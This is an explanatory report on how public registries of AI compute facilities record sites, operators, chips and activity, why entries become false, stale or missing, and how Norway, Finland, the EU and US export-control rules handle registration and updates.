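# Verifying Declared AI Training Compute Facilities and Keeping Registries Current

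## What a compute registry records and how it can be wrong

A compute registry is a public authority's list of the places that house computing equipment for artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. Each place on the list is a declared facility, meaning that its operator or its government has told the authority that it holds equipment a rule covers. Such lists are appealing partly because officials can count chips, which they can't do with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to control than those inputs because it is a physical asset.

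The list helps only while its entries are true, and data centres change hands, equipment and purpose quickly.

### Why authorities register the site and not the run

A training run creates an AI model by using thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it mostly uses the same chips. The usual chip is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which does many simple calculations at once.

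Training is demanding because all those chips have to work together as one machine. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta, where each rack of servers holds up to 72 Nvidia GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, more than a hundred American homes use on average. Liquid flows through cold plates on the chips and carries the heat to a very large chiller plant. The GPUs trade data between racks at 800 gigabits per second, and Microsoft put the racks on two floors to shorten the cables and reduce delay.

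A compute facility leaves evidence that an authority can register, such as an address, a grid connection, building permits and cooling equipment. A training run leaves far less, because it is software that runs for a limited time, and the facility can be used for something else the following month.

Colossus 1, a data centre in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, went through that change. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, leased all of it to the rival developer Anthropic in May 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic planned to use the capacity for subscribers to its Claude models, which means inference. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a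 different account from Bloomberg, in which network delays and mismatched chips had hampered attempts to link the building with the company's other sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated log by a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes no major change to the site between February and mid-June 2026 apart from some solar panels. If a register had listed the site's address, its chips and its use as "training", only the use would have gone out of date.

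Developers also do not keep separate fleets for training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference.

A training run can also span several sites. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites with a dedicated fibre network, and a company manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The trouble at Colossus 1 suggests that linking sites is still hard when they weren't designed for it. But if it gets easier, a register that lists only giant sites will omit smaller ones that share a large run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carrying out such a run.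 They expect developers acting openly to keep using a few big data centres, and cheats to spread out. They would therefore rather track chips than buildings, though they concede that in practice an authority should do both.

So a site register records capacity. What anyone did with the capacity is a separate matter, and a much harder one to check.

### Four claims in one entry

Here is an invented entry, with only the fields that matter for now.

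| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Millrace Data Centre, Unit 4, Dock Road, Easthaven |
| Operator | Corran Hosting Ltd |
| Equipment | 10,080 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 140 racks; 21 megawatts of IT power |
| Status | Operating since 1 March 2026 |

The registry entry contains four claims: the site exists, Corran runs it, the declared chips are there, and it is active. An official who confirms one claim learns less about the others than it might seem.

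The claim that the site exists is the least able to be wrong by itself, because the other three claims depend on it. A wrong address is about the clearest example of that happening. An inspector drives to Dock Road and finds that Unit 4 is a tyre warehouse. Corran is a real company and does run 10,080 chips, but in another town.

A registry entry can name the wrong operator even when its physical details are correct. Suppose Corran, the listed operator, sold its hosting contract in June. The racks are still full and busy, but a letter to Corran now reaches a firm that has no access to the building and no duty to answer for it.

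Wrong chips are harder to spot. Corran could ship the B200s abroad and fill the hall with older Nvidia H100s. By the per-chip power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 21 megawatts will run about 14,500 H100s, which together have a little over half the computing capacity of the declared B200s. The electricity meter would read about the same, and a visitor who only counted buildings and listened for fans would not notice the swap.

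Finally, a facility may have all its equipment in place but not be running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a log of OpenAI's flagship campus in Texas, records that two buildings looked complete from above on 24 March 2026. Epoch's analysts did not count them as operational until late May, partly because Oracle, which owns the chips, had said in April that only 200 megawatts were in use. A registry can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary outage as a closure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, which would be a poor reason to remove them from a registry. An operational standard, the written test for whether a registered facility counts as active, sets where to draw the line.

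Even a steady power draw is weaker evidence than it seems, because the useful computing behind it can vary more than the power does. Large training jobs make a site's power demand swing, which disrupts the grid, so Microsoft has developed software that gives the chips extra work during lulls, along with on-site energy storage that masks the swings.

### False, stale and missing

Suppose an official discovers that Corran does not run Millrace. It matters a good deal whether it ever did.

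If Corran never ran the site, the entry is false, meaning it was untrue when someone made it. The registry should catch a false entry at registration, by asking for a lease or a power contract or by sending someone to look. If Corran ran the site until June, the entry is stale, meaning it was once true but no longer is. No check at registration in March could have caught this, because the entry was accurate then. Catching stale entries requires checks that continue after registration. The registry can require renewal, where the operator must confirm the entry at set intervals or lose it, or it can watch for activity signals, which are evidence, such as metered electricity, that does not depend on the operator's word.

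Registry entries can quickly go out of date even when everyone reports honestly, as the plans for Abilene show. Developers first meant the site for cryptocurrency mining. From mid-2025, Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe discussed expanding the campus from about 1.2 to 2.0 gigawatts. The talks collapsed, and Tom's Hardware reported Meta as a possible tenant for the space. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports that Microsoft then took on two new buildings there in March 2026. If an authority had registered the planned expansion under OpenAI's name, the entry would have been wrong by that spring, even though every party had filed in good faith. Recording a facility's lifecycle status (planned, under construction, operating, suspended, closed or dismantled) at least shows readers which entries are likely to change.

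An omission is a facility that should be in the register but is not. Renewal reminders cannot correct an omission, because the authority does not know whom to send them to. The authority has to search outside its own list, and it needs an independent total to compare the list with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes checking declared clusters against records of where chips went and using satellite and thermal images to look for large undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also divides verification into declared and undeclared compute.

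Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the database's site list with an estimate of all AI chips sold, and puts the list's coverage at 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch's staff look for data centres full-time, yet they may be missing half the capacity. They suspect that sites under 100 megawatts make up a good deal of what is missing. Epoch has no legal power to demand declarations and mostly looks for the biggest sites, so a government should do better within its own borders.

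The kind of error also affects what should happen to the operator. A false entry may justify revocation, the withdrawal of a registration for cause. If an entry went out of date without any intent to deceive, it usually calls for a correction, or at most a suspension until somebody confirms the facts.

### Who should do the registering

The Millrace entry has room for one company. Real sites often involve more because of colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling for your computers in someone else's building. The building owner, chip owner, operator and customer can be four separate companies, each of which can truthfully say it does not know something the authority wants to know.

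At least five companies are involved in the original Abilene campus. According to a report by The Information, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Crusoe is building the campus, the asset manager Blue Owl and the fund Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of it, and Oracle has leased it for 15 years and rents the chips to OpenAI. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings had been "delivered to the customer". Epoch's analysts reasoned that because Oracle owns the chips and does not run the facility, "delivered" probably meant that the chips were installed and ready. If Crusoe had said the same thing, it might have meant that the buildings had power but no chips.

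Any of the four could carry the duty to register.

- The building owner is the easiest to find, through land records and permits, and the building stays put. But the owner may be an investment fund that has never seen the inside of a server hall.
- The chip owner knows what it bought, and an authority can compare its answer with the seller's records. Its chips can move to another building, though, and then the entry has to follow them.
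- The operator has the keys, the staff and the meter readings, so it can best say whether the place is running. It may not know what a tenant keeps inside a locked cage.
- The customer alone knows what job the chips are doing. It is also the party most likely to change, and the hardest to identify from outside.

In the Epoch AI database, 82 of 96 sites have a street address and 86 have a named chip owner, but only 71 have a named user. Epoch marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a register of chip owners would have few entries for either company.

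The operator seems to be the best default choice for who must report, since it is the one party that can both answer questions and give inspectors access to the site. Norway, for example, defines the operator in law and places the duty on it. But the operator's information about the chips is second-hand, so a register that covers chips should require the operator to name their owner, and the registrar should then ask the owner about them.

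### The units

Four measures recur in rules about AI sites, and people mix them up often enough to produce wrong entries without any intent to deceive.

**Megawatts of IT power** measure the electricity available to servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The overhead factors that Epoch AI has worked out for recent Nvidia systems can be applied to Millrace, whose 10,080 GPUs alone draw about 12 megawatts. The rest of each server multiplies this by 1.53, to 18.5 megawatts. Switches and other shared equipment multiply that by 1.14, to 21 megawatts, which is the IT power in the entry. The building adds a further factor of 1.4, for a total of 29.5 megawatts, so the GPUs account for less than half of the site's power capacity.

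**Power usage effectiveness (PUE)**, the ratio used in that final step, is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over some period. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while larger data centres in an industry survey averaged 1.44. Epoch uses "peak PUE", the ratio of facility to IT power capacity at full load, and assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

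An entry that lists only "megawatts" could therefore be off by 40% even if nobody lied. Published figures can have the same problem. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, but didn't make clear whether that meant IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch's model gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s if so, and just over 1 million if the figure covers whole facilities.

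A facility's power capacity is also different from its consumption. Epoch AI reports that data centres of this kind typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Millrace has a capacity of 29.5 megawatts, so its meter would typically show an average of 18 to 24. An official who saw a reading of 20 and concluded that a third of the chips were missing would be wrongly accusing the operator.

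**H100-equivalents** put different chips on one scale. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A site's H100-equivalents are its total rated 8-bit speed divided by that figure. Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. An H200 counts the same as an H100 and a B200 counts as roughly 2.5, so those 230,000 chips make 276,000 H100-equivalents. Millrace has about 25,500 H100-equivalents.

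**Total processing performance (TPP)** is the measure in American export controls, and it applies to a single chip. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-then-add pairs the chip can theoretically perform per second, at most. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each pair as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. If a chip handles several sizes, its highest score counts. The rule excludes the doubled speed that makers often advertise for data with many zeros.

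The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also fall under the controls if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the main threshold, and a B200 has about 40,000. For chips that score highest at 8 bits, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives H100-equivalents.

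Both figures are datasheet maximums, so they would be the same whether the 10,080 B200s were running in Millrace or still in their boxes.

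## European data centre registers: Norway, Finland and the EU database

Norway and the European Union already run data centre registers, and Finland's government has asked parliament to create one. All three set their entry threshold in electrical power, not chips. They cover data centres of every kind, so a bank's server hall and an AI training site can appear in the same register. They differ most in how entries are kept current. Norwegian operators must report a change when it happens, and the Finnish bill would require the same. Operators reporting to the EU database submit new figures once a year.

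### Norway: send the form and switch on

Norway's duty for data centre operators to register took effect on 1 January 2025 under a new Electronic Communications Act. The digitalisation ministry's data centre regulation, *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024), sets out the details. Operators must register with Nkom, the national communications authority, before they start up. Those already running had until 1 July 2025.

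An operator may start work as soon as it has sent the registration form. Nkom's slides for the industry (Datacenter Forum, *The new data centre regulation*) describe the duty as "not an approval scheme". Nobody has to check an entry before the site opens, so a false one can get into the register.

A company that sells data centre services (space, power, cooling and security for other people's computers) must register as an operator, however small it is. A company that runs a data centre for its own use must register once its subscribed electrical capacity exceeds 0.5 megawatts, unless it belongs to the armed forces or the police.

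Norway's 0.5 megawatt threshold applies to subscribed capacity, which is the power a site has contracted to draw for cooling as well as computers. With the 1.4 overhead factor from the Millrace example, a site at that threshold has about 0.36 megawatts for IT equipment. The EU and Finnish thresholds are also 0.5 megawatts but count only IT power, so Norway's threshold covers smaller sites.

Legal 500's *Building For Compliance, Not Just For Capacity* (2026), a commentary in a legal directory, applies the definition of an operator to shared buildings. A landlord that sells data centre services is an operator even if it has only one customer. A software company that rents racks to run its own product generally isn't, but it becomes one if it sells hosting in those racks to others or installs and runs more than 0.5 megawatts of equipment for its internal business. Where several companies qualify,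 each has to comply, and they can divide the work by contract but each remains legally responsible.

A site with as many parties as Abilene could have several registered operators in Norway. The responsible company is then less likely to be missing from the register, but the data centres are harder to count. Because the act defines a data centre as a facility, part of a facility or a group of facilities, one building may well appear as two data centres.

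The form has eleven items:

- the operator's name, its company number or legal status, its address and its website
- the physical location of its data centres
- a representative who can turn up in person, with the authority and knowledge to deal with officials
- the services on offer, and any Norwegian public bodies among the customers
- the subscribed electrical capacity, and an estimate of the share of power that will go to mining cryptocurrency
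- the expected start date

Of the four claims in the Millrace entry, this covers the site and the operator fairly well but has nothing on chips. Its only information on activity is the *expected* start, so a site that never opened and one that has run for a year could have identical entries unless the operator sends an update.

Operators must report any change to the registered information, including closure, as soon as possible and within two weeks. But the regulation sets no date for confirming that nothing has changed. Nkom can inspect sites in person and can fine a company up to 5% of its annual turnover for deliberately or carelessly breaking the registration rules.

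The question about cryptocurrency reflects one reason for the register. In the Norwegian Government's *Høringsnotat*, the consultation paper that proposed the duty, the ministry said that the authorities needed an overview of data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency. DCD (2025), a trade publication, reported that the law was also meant to discourage miners from coming. It quoted the energy minister, Terje Aasland, calling mining "an example of a type of business we do not want in Norway".

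Registration shows the state where cryptocurrency miners are, if they answer honestly, but doesn't by itself stop them from mining. Their answers can also go out of date. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* (November 2026) counts six working cryptocurrency sites totalling about 0.2 gigawatts and says that some of their operators are already converting to AI. One large site stopped mining ahead of its conversion, and the drop was visible in the power use of a whole electricity price area. A register entry listing that site as "100% cryptocurrency" would have become outdated even though the operator and building hadn't changed.

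### Who is missing from the Norwegian register

By 2026 the register held 111 data centres and 59 commercial operators, according to Dagens PS's *Polisen*, a Swedish news report on the 2026 money-laundering risk assessment by Økokrim, Norway's economic crime authority. Økokrim included data centres in the assessment for the first time, and called the authorities' lack of experience and knowledge of the industry a significant vulnerability. Økokrim's head, Pål Lønseth, said officials do not necessarily know who really owns a data centre or where the money came from. The industry association firmly rejected the idea that money laundering is a general problem in the sector, and said the assessment showed how little Økokrim understood the business.

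The register can't be used to settle that argument because the eleven items don't include ownership. They don't include private customers either. In the chapter *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* of its 2025 strategy, the government says operators should instead have up-to-date names and contact details for their customers and give them to Nkom or the police on specific terms.

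Sources disagree about whether the 111 sites are all of Norway's data centres. The law firm SANDS says in *Data Centre Regulation* (2026) that the regulation has given the authorities a "complete overview" of the country's data centres. A summer 2026 editorial in the engineering magazine TU says the authorities do not know whether every company that should have registered has done so.

TU's claim is more believable, since a list of registered companies can't by itself show who is missing. Nkom's first round of supervision would not have helped much either, because it wasn't meant to check whether the entries were true or to find unregistered operators. According to Nkom's *Tilsynsrapport, IKT-sikkerhet i datasenter* (2026), the authority picked 17 operators in autumn 2025 and had them score their own IT security with an online tool. They averaged 7.7 out of 10. Nkom did this on paper, with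 no individual follow-up, mainly to introduce itself to the industry and see how mature the industry's security was.

Nkom could estimate how many data centres its register is missing by comparing it with an independent list, such as a trade directory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directory lists 90 Norwegian data centres and Nkom finds 72 of them, or 80%, in its register. If sites in the directory are as likely to register as other sites, the register also holds about 80% of all sites. Its 111 entries would then imply a total of about 139, with about 28 missing.

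That assumption probably understates the gap, because the companies that advertise in directories are likely to be the same ones that fill in government forms. More practically, matching the names gives Nkom 18 addresses to write to.

Nkom could also check its register against electricity data. Statnett, the national grid operator, believes that about 800 megawatts of data centres are connected in Norway, according to TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway, but we can’t have all types*. Nkom has every registered operator's subscribed capacity and could compare the total with Statnett's figure. The two wouldn't match exactly, because a site may subscribe to more power than it uses and an operator may sublet to another registered operator. But a total of only 500 megawatts would indicate that the register was missing capacity.

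### From registration to licensing

Data centres register with Nkom when they start up, which is late if the state wants to know what is planned. According to Rystad, 4.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity have a grid reservation, about five times the connected capacity. Another 10.8 gigawatts are in the queue (TechRadar reports 9.1), and 18 more are at the inquiry stage. None of these projects has to be in Nkom's register yet.

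The Socialist Left Party proposed a national licensing system for data centres, with openness about their owners and customers. According to the minister's letter to the Storting, Norway's parliament, the sponsors worried that nobody controlled how many data centres the country would get, or where. In March 2026, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*, parliament asked the government to review the effects of further growth and to propose a ban on new cryptocurrency data centres.

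On 9 November 2026 the government went further and announced a licensing scheme. Statnett stopped granting grid reservations to new data centres the same day, and expects the halt to last until at least August 2027. Connected sites can keep operating, and projects with a reservation keep their place, but Rystad notes that they still need Statnett's technical approval before they connect. The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026) reports that licences will favour data centres that serve defence, the police, health services and other critical infrastructure, while global cloud companies and cryptocurrency firms will find it harder to get land and power. According to Rystad, new cryptocurrency sites can't get a licence.

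An operator currently gains nothing from a false entry and loses little by not registering unless Nkom finds it. Under a licence that allocates electricity by stated purpose, an applicant would have a reason to describe its site as health infrastructure and later use it for something else. Norway would then need much better checks on how operators say they use their sites.

### Finland's bill: following a site through its life

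Finland's government sent its data centre register bill, HE 282/2026, to parliament on 29 October 2026. Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026) describes the bill's contents. Parliament was still considering the bill on 20 November, and the government wants it to take effect on 1 April 2027. The register would belong to the National Emergency Supply Agency, which looks after the country's stockpiles and critical infrastructure.

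The bill covers data centres with at least 0.5 megawatts of planned or installed IT power, whether they are planned, under construction or running. An operator would have to notify the agency within 30 days of signing a grid connection agreement, and in any case before building starts. Operators of sites that had already reached that stage when the law took effect would have until 30 June 2027 to notify it.

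The grid agreement is a sensible trigger for registration because it comes early, a large data centre can hardly do without one, and the grid company has its own copy. The bill would also let the agency share details of individual sites with grid operators that need them for their statutory tasks. If a grid company noticed that a large new customer was missing from the register and reported it, the agency would learn of the omission before construction began. It is unclear whether grid companies would have to report such omissions.

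The notification goes well beyond Norway's, covering who controls the site, its intended use and timetable, its capacity, its electricity and water use, and its backup power. Operators would also forecast their electricity demand for five years. Unusually, they must name the countries from which staff maintain or administer the site remotely. If a data centre has no staff on site, this may be the only indication of where the people running it are.

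After that, the operator reports events:

| What happens | When the operator must report it |
|---|---|
| Change of owner, controlling party or operator | Within 60 days |
| Project or operations start, pause, restart or end | Within 30 days |
| Significant change in size or nature | Generally in advance, with exemptions for some changes in IT power |

These events correspond closely to the lifecycle statuses a register needs, and the separate notice for a suspension is especially useful. Norway's register does not distinguish an idle site from one at full load, whereas Finland's would require the operator to report when it stopped and when it restarted. The value of these notices would depend heavily on how officials distinguish a suspension from an outage, because the agency would learn very little from a notice for every episode like the cooling failure at Abilene.

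The agency could not forbid anyone to build or operate a data centre, but it could order an operator to comply and back the order with a conditional fine, which the operator pays only if it ignores the order. This penalty is mild compared with 5% of turnover, but it suits the problem quite well because the agency mainly wants the missing form.

A register that includes planned data centres will also list some that are never built. Rystad checked satellite images of Nordic data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028 and found no construction under way for just over a third of the capacity. Some of those projects may still open on time, but others will be abandoned. Finnish developers would have to report the end of a project within 30 days, but a developer that has run out of money or moved on has little reason to do so. I expect "planned" entries to need removal most often.

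### The EU database and its missing sites

The EU's register grew out of energy policy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database by 15 May each year, either directly or through a national scheme. Each report covers the previous calendar year. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024.

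An operator files separately for each data centre, including each one on a shared campus. Each filing includes the names and contact details of the owner and the operator, the type of data centre, and the month it began providing services. It also includes many measurements, such as installed IT power, floor area, and energy and water use.

An inspector's use of an entry is limited because it gives the site's location as a municipality code, not a street address, and may list an installed power the site never had. If the installed power changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, so a site that grew from 10 to 20 megawatts at midyear would appear as 15.

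Outsiders can't check the entries because the Commission and the member states must keep the data on individual sites confidential and publish only totals and averages. The directive behind the scheme requires operators to publish much of the information themselves, but it exempts trade secrets. Operators must still send the Commission whatever they withhold from the public, as the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains.

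The best measure of how many sites are missing comes from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by the consultancy EY and two research institutes. By 20 June 2025, nine months after the first deadline, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) had reported. The share varied widely between countries.

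| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Without Germany, the share falls to 25%. Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, have a zero in the table. Estonia's zero is slightly misleading because three of its data centres did report, but they gave ranges that the researchers couldn't use.

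The figure of 2,199 is rough. No member state could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory, so the researchers started from Data Center Map, an online directory to which operators submit their own listings, and adjusted it with other sources and with figures from national associations and industry. For Germany, the report gives 456 data centres in one place and 529, from a different directory, in another. The second figure would cut Germany's share from 73% to 63%.

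The 500-kilowatt threshold is a bigger problem for estimating the reporting rate than the directories are. Only 608 of the 770 reporting sites had declared more than 500 kilowatts. Many of the others were smaller, partly because German law requires reports from 300 kilowatts, and some gave no capacity. Nobody knows how many of the 2,199 sites are above the threshold. If all of them are, 28% of the sites required to report did so, and if half are, 55% did. The researchers concluded that they couldn't give an accurate success rate.

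*Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a newer count that would change the result again: almost 2,800 data centres in the EU, with another 163 under construction. Some of the difference comes from two years of growth, and some surely comes from what each list counts as a data centre.

Comparing totals also doesn't show which sites are missing. The researchers received anonymous data that gave only the country of each data centre. They could calculate the difference of 121 between the German totals of 456 and 335, but couldn't tell which data centres were absent or whether some of the 335 were missing from the directory. National governments could match the names one by one, as in the Norwegian example, because the regulation gives them access to every entry from their own territory.

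According to the report, the gap arose because national authorities were late or had no working system, operators had technical trouble with bulk uploads, and colocation companies often lacked data that belonged to their customers.

### Complete forms, doubtful numbers

Operators who did report filled in most of the form. All of them gave a start year, 97% gave a valid figure for total energy use, and 94% gave one for installed IT power. To count as valid, a figure only had to be present, and not zero where zero made no sense.

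The researchers then checked the numbers for plausibility and judged 76.8% of the data centres reliable overall. One test used full-load hours, a year's energy use divided by installed power. If Millrace's 21 megawatts of IT equipment used 105,000 megawatt-hours in a year, it would have 5,000 full-load hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result points to an error. A result below 50 means the site hardly ran or somebody entered a wrong number. Only 68.7% passed this test, so a site could be judged reliable overall without passing every test.

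Incorrect entries can greatly distort the totals. The average reporting site had 17.1 megawatts of installed IT power, while the median had 1.3. Across 770 sites, that average implies about 13 gigawatts, more than the 12 gigawatts that Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives for the whole EU's capacity in 2025. Yet the average site's energy use equals a continuous draw of 2.3 megawatts. A few operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts. The researchers suspected unit errors elsewhere in the same table.

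Unusual figures can be accurate. According to the report, a new data centre may run its cooling and charge its batteries for months before it has many servers, which makes it look very inefficient. An authority could use that pattern to identify sites that have power but aren't really operating yet, but it would be relying on the operator's own figures until it compared them with the electricity supplier's. An operator who invented a data centre and reported plausible figures for it would pass all of these tests.

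The later rounds don't seem to have fixed much. According to *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), by the data centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, confidentiality concerns compromised the 2025 round. The Netherlands published its data first and more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent quality problems. The third round was due in May 2026, according to the industry association EUDCA (2025). In spring 2026 the European Commission listed a published analysis only for the 2024 round, and promised a further assessment as part of a package of energy-efficiency measures.

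That package may give operators a stronger reason to care about their entries. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes a revised draft, published on 2 July 2026, that would use the database as a main source for each data centre's mandatory rating and label.

### Reporting changes or reporting every year

Suppose Corran hands Millrace to another operator on 10 June 2026, and all three sets of rules apply. The authority should know by 24 June under Norway's rules and by 9 August under Finland's. The EU database needn't show the new operator until 15 May 2027, eleven months after the handover. A change in early January might not appear there for up to sixteen months.

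Event-based reporting is faster and also records when something happened, but the operators most likely to have out-of-date entries are also the least likely to send a notice. If Nkom hears nothing about a site for three years, it can't tell from that alone whether nothing has changed or whether, for example, the company went bankrupt and the person who knew about the register left.

Annual reporting makes a missing report informative. If a data centre reported in 2025 but not in 2026, an official knows which site to follow up and when its report was due. This works only for sites that have reported before. In the first EU round, nobody could tell a missing report from a data centre that didn't exist, which is why the researchers had to use a commercial directory. The regulation also has no separate closure notice, so officials can't tell whether a site has shut or ignored the deadline until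 they contact it.

The two methods catch different errors, so a compute registry should probably use both. It would require prompt notice of changes in operator, equipment or status, and a short yearly confirmation even when nothing has changed. The confirmation could be much lighter than the EU's form, since its main purpose is to show that someone is still there to answer. Authorities that run aircraft and radio registers have had to decide how long to wait before an unconfirmed entry lapses.

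Finland may unintentionally end up with both annual reports and event notices. Its larger data centres must already report to the EU each year, and the bill would add event notices to a national agency. Legal 500 advises operators to make sure the two sets of figures agree. Finnish officials could run the same comparison and ask about any site that appears in only one set. Only 25 of an estimated 72 data centres reported in the first EU round, so officials would have many sites to ask about at first.

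## United States reporting rules: computing clusters, approved data centres and California

The United States came closest to a national register of AI training sites in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the main federal rules have concerned American chips in other countries, while California has passed a reporting law for data centres in the state.

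### The cluster reports that ended in 2025

The order covered a cluster if its machines were in one data centre, communicated at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. That is about 50,500 H100s at the chip's 8-bit speed. Millrace, with the equivalent of 25,500 H100s, would have reached about half the threshold. Colossus 1 would have had more than five times the threshold if its three kinds of chip shared a network.

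However, the order did not specify a bit length. An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so an owner who counted 16-bit operations would have put the threshold at about 101,000 H100s.

Developers had a separate duty to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A cluster just large enough to be reportable would reach that total in about 12 days at its theoretical top speed, or in about a month if a real training run achieved 40% of that speed. Officials would therefore have known about any single site that could produce a reportable model within a month. A developer who spread the work over several smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart feared, would have had to report the model but none of the sites.

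In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It kept the computing threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. An American company would have had to notify BIS in any quarter in which it acquired or developed a qualifying cluster, or planned to do so within six months. It would then have had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to add.

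Those follow-up filings would have made a missing report informative for nearly two years. After that, the company could have stopped filing, and its entry could have become outdated without anyone noticing. BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, removing the instruction the rule was meant to carry out.

### Approved data centres abroad

Meanwhile, BIS had started a second scheme, for data centres outside the United States. Suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries. From October 2024, a data centre could apply to become a Data Center Validated End User. If BIS approved it, suppliers could ship to it without getting a licence for each order. BIS already ran a similar scheme for companies in China and India. The new one was open to data centres in any other country where the chips needed a licence, except countries under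 a US arms embargo.

Applicants had to reveal far more than operators do in Norway or Finland. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which contains the rule, lists what they had to provide:

- their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it
- any dealings with organisations on American sanctions or export blacklists
- their physical security, and their rules on who could enter the building or log in
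- an information security plan, including how much compute each type of use required
- their network design, service providers and supply chain controls

The applicant's government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments assessed each application and considered, among other things, whether to visit the site before approving it.

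According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants seeking easier access to chips for their data centres also had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by American officials. This mattered because those officials have no general right to enter a building in another country.

After approval, the data centre reported to BIS every January and July. Each report covered its current inventory of chips, when they had arrived and who had received them, how the data centre was using its compute, and what each customer was doing with it. Companies that re-exported chips to the data centre from a third country filed their own half-yearly reports, with quantities. BIS could therefore have compared the two sets of reports, which came from parties with different interests. If re-exporters had reported sending Millrace 10,080 chips and Corran's inventory showed 9,500, BIS would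 have known to ask about the other 580.

BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* also covered changes between reports. It treated the information in an application as "continuing representations" and required the applicant to report any material change promptly. If Corran had named three customers in its application and then taken on a fourth without telling BIS, it would have been misrepresenting its current customers, even though the application was accurate when filed. The approval applied to specific data centres. A company could move chips between its own approved sites within a country but needed specific permission to re-export them.

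BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an authorisation "entirely or in part", so it could presumably have removed one of a company's sites and left the others approved. The section granting this power sets out no grounds for using it, no notice period and no appeal. It also sets no operational standard, so an approved operator could not have learned from it how long a site could stand idle before losing its status.

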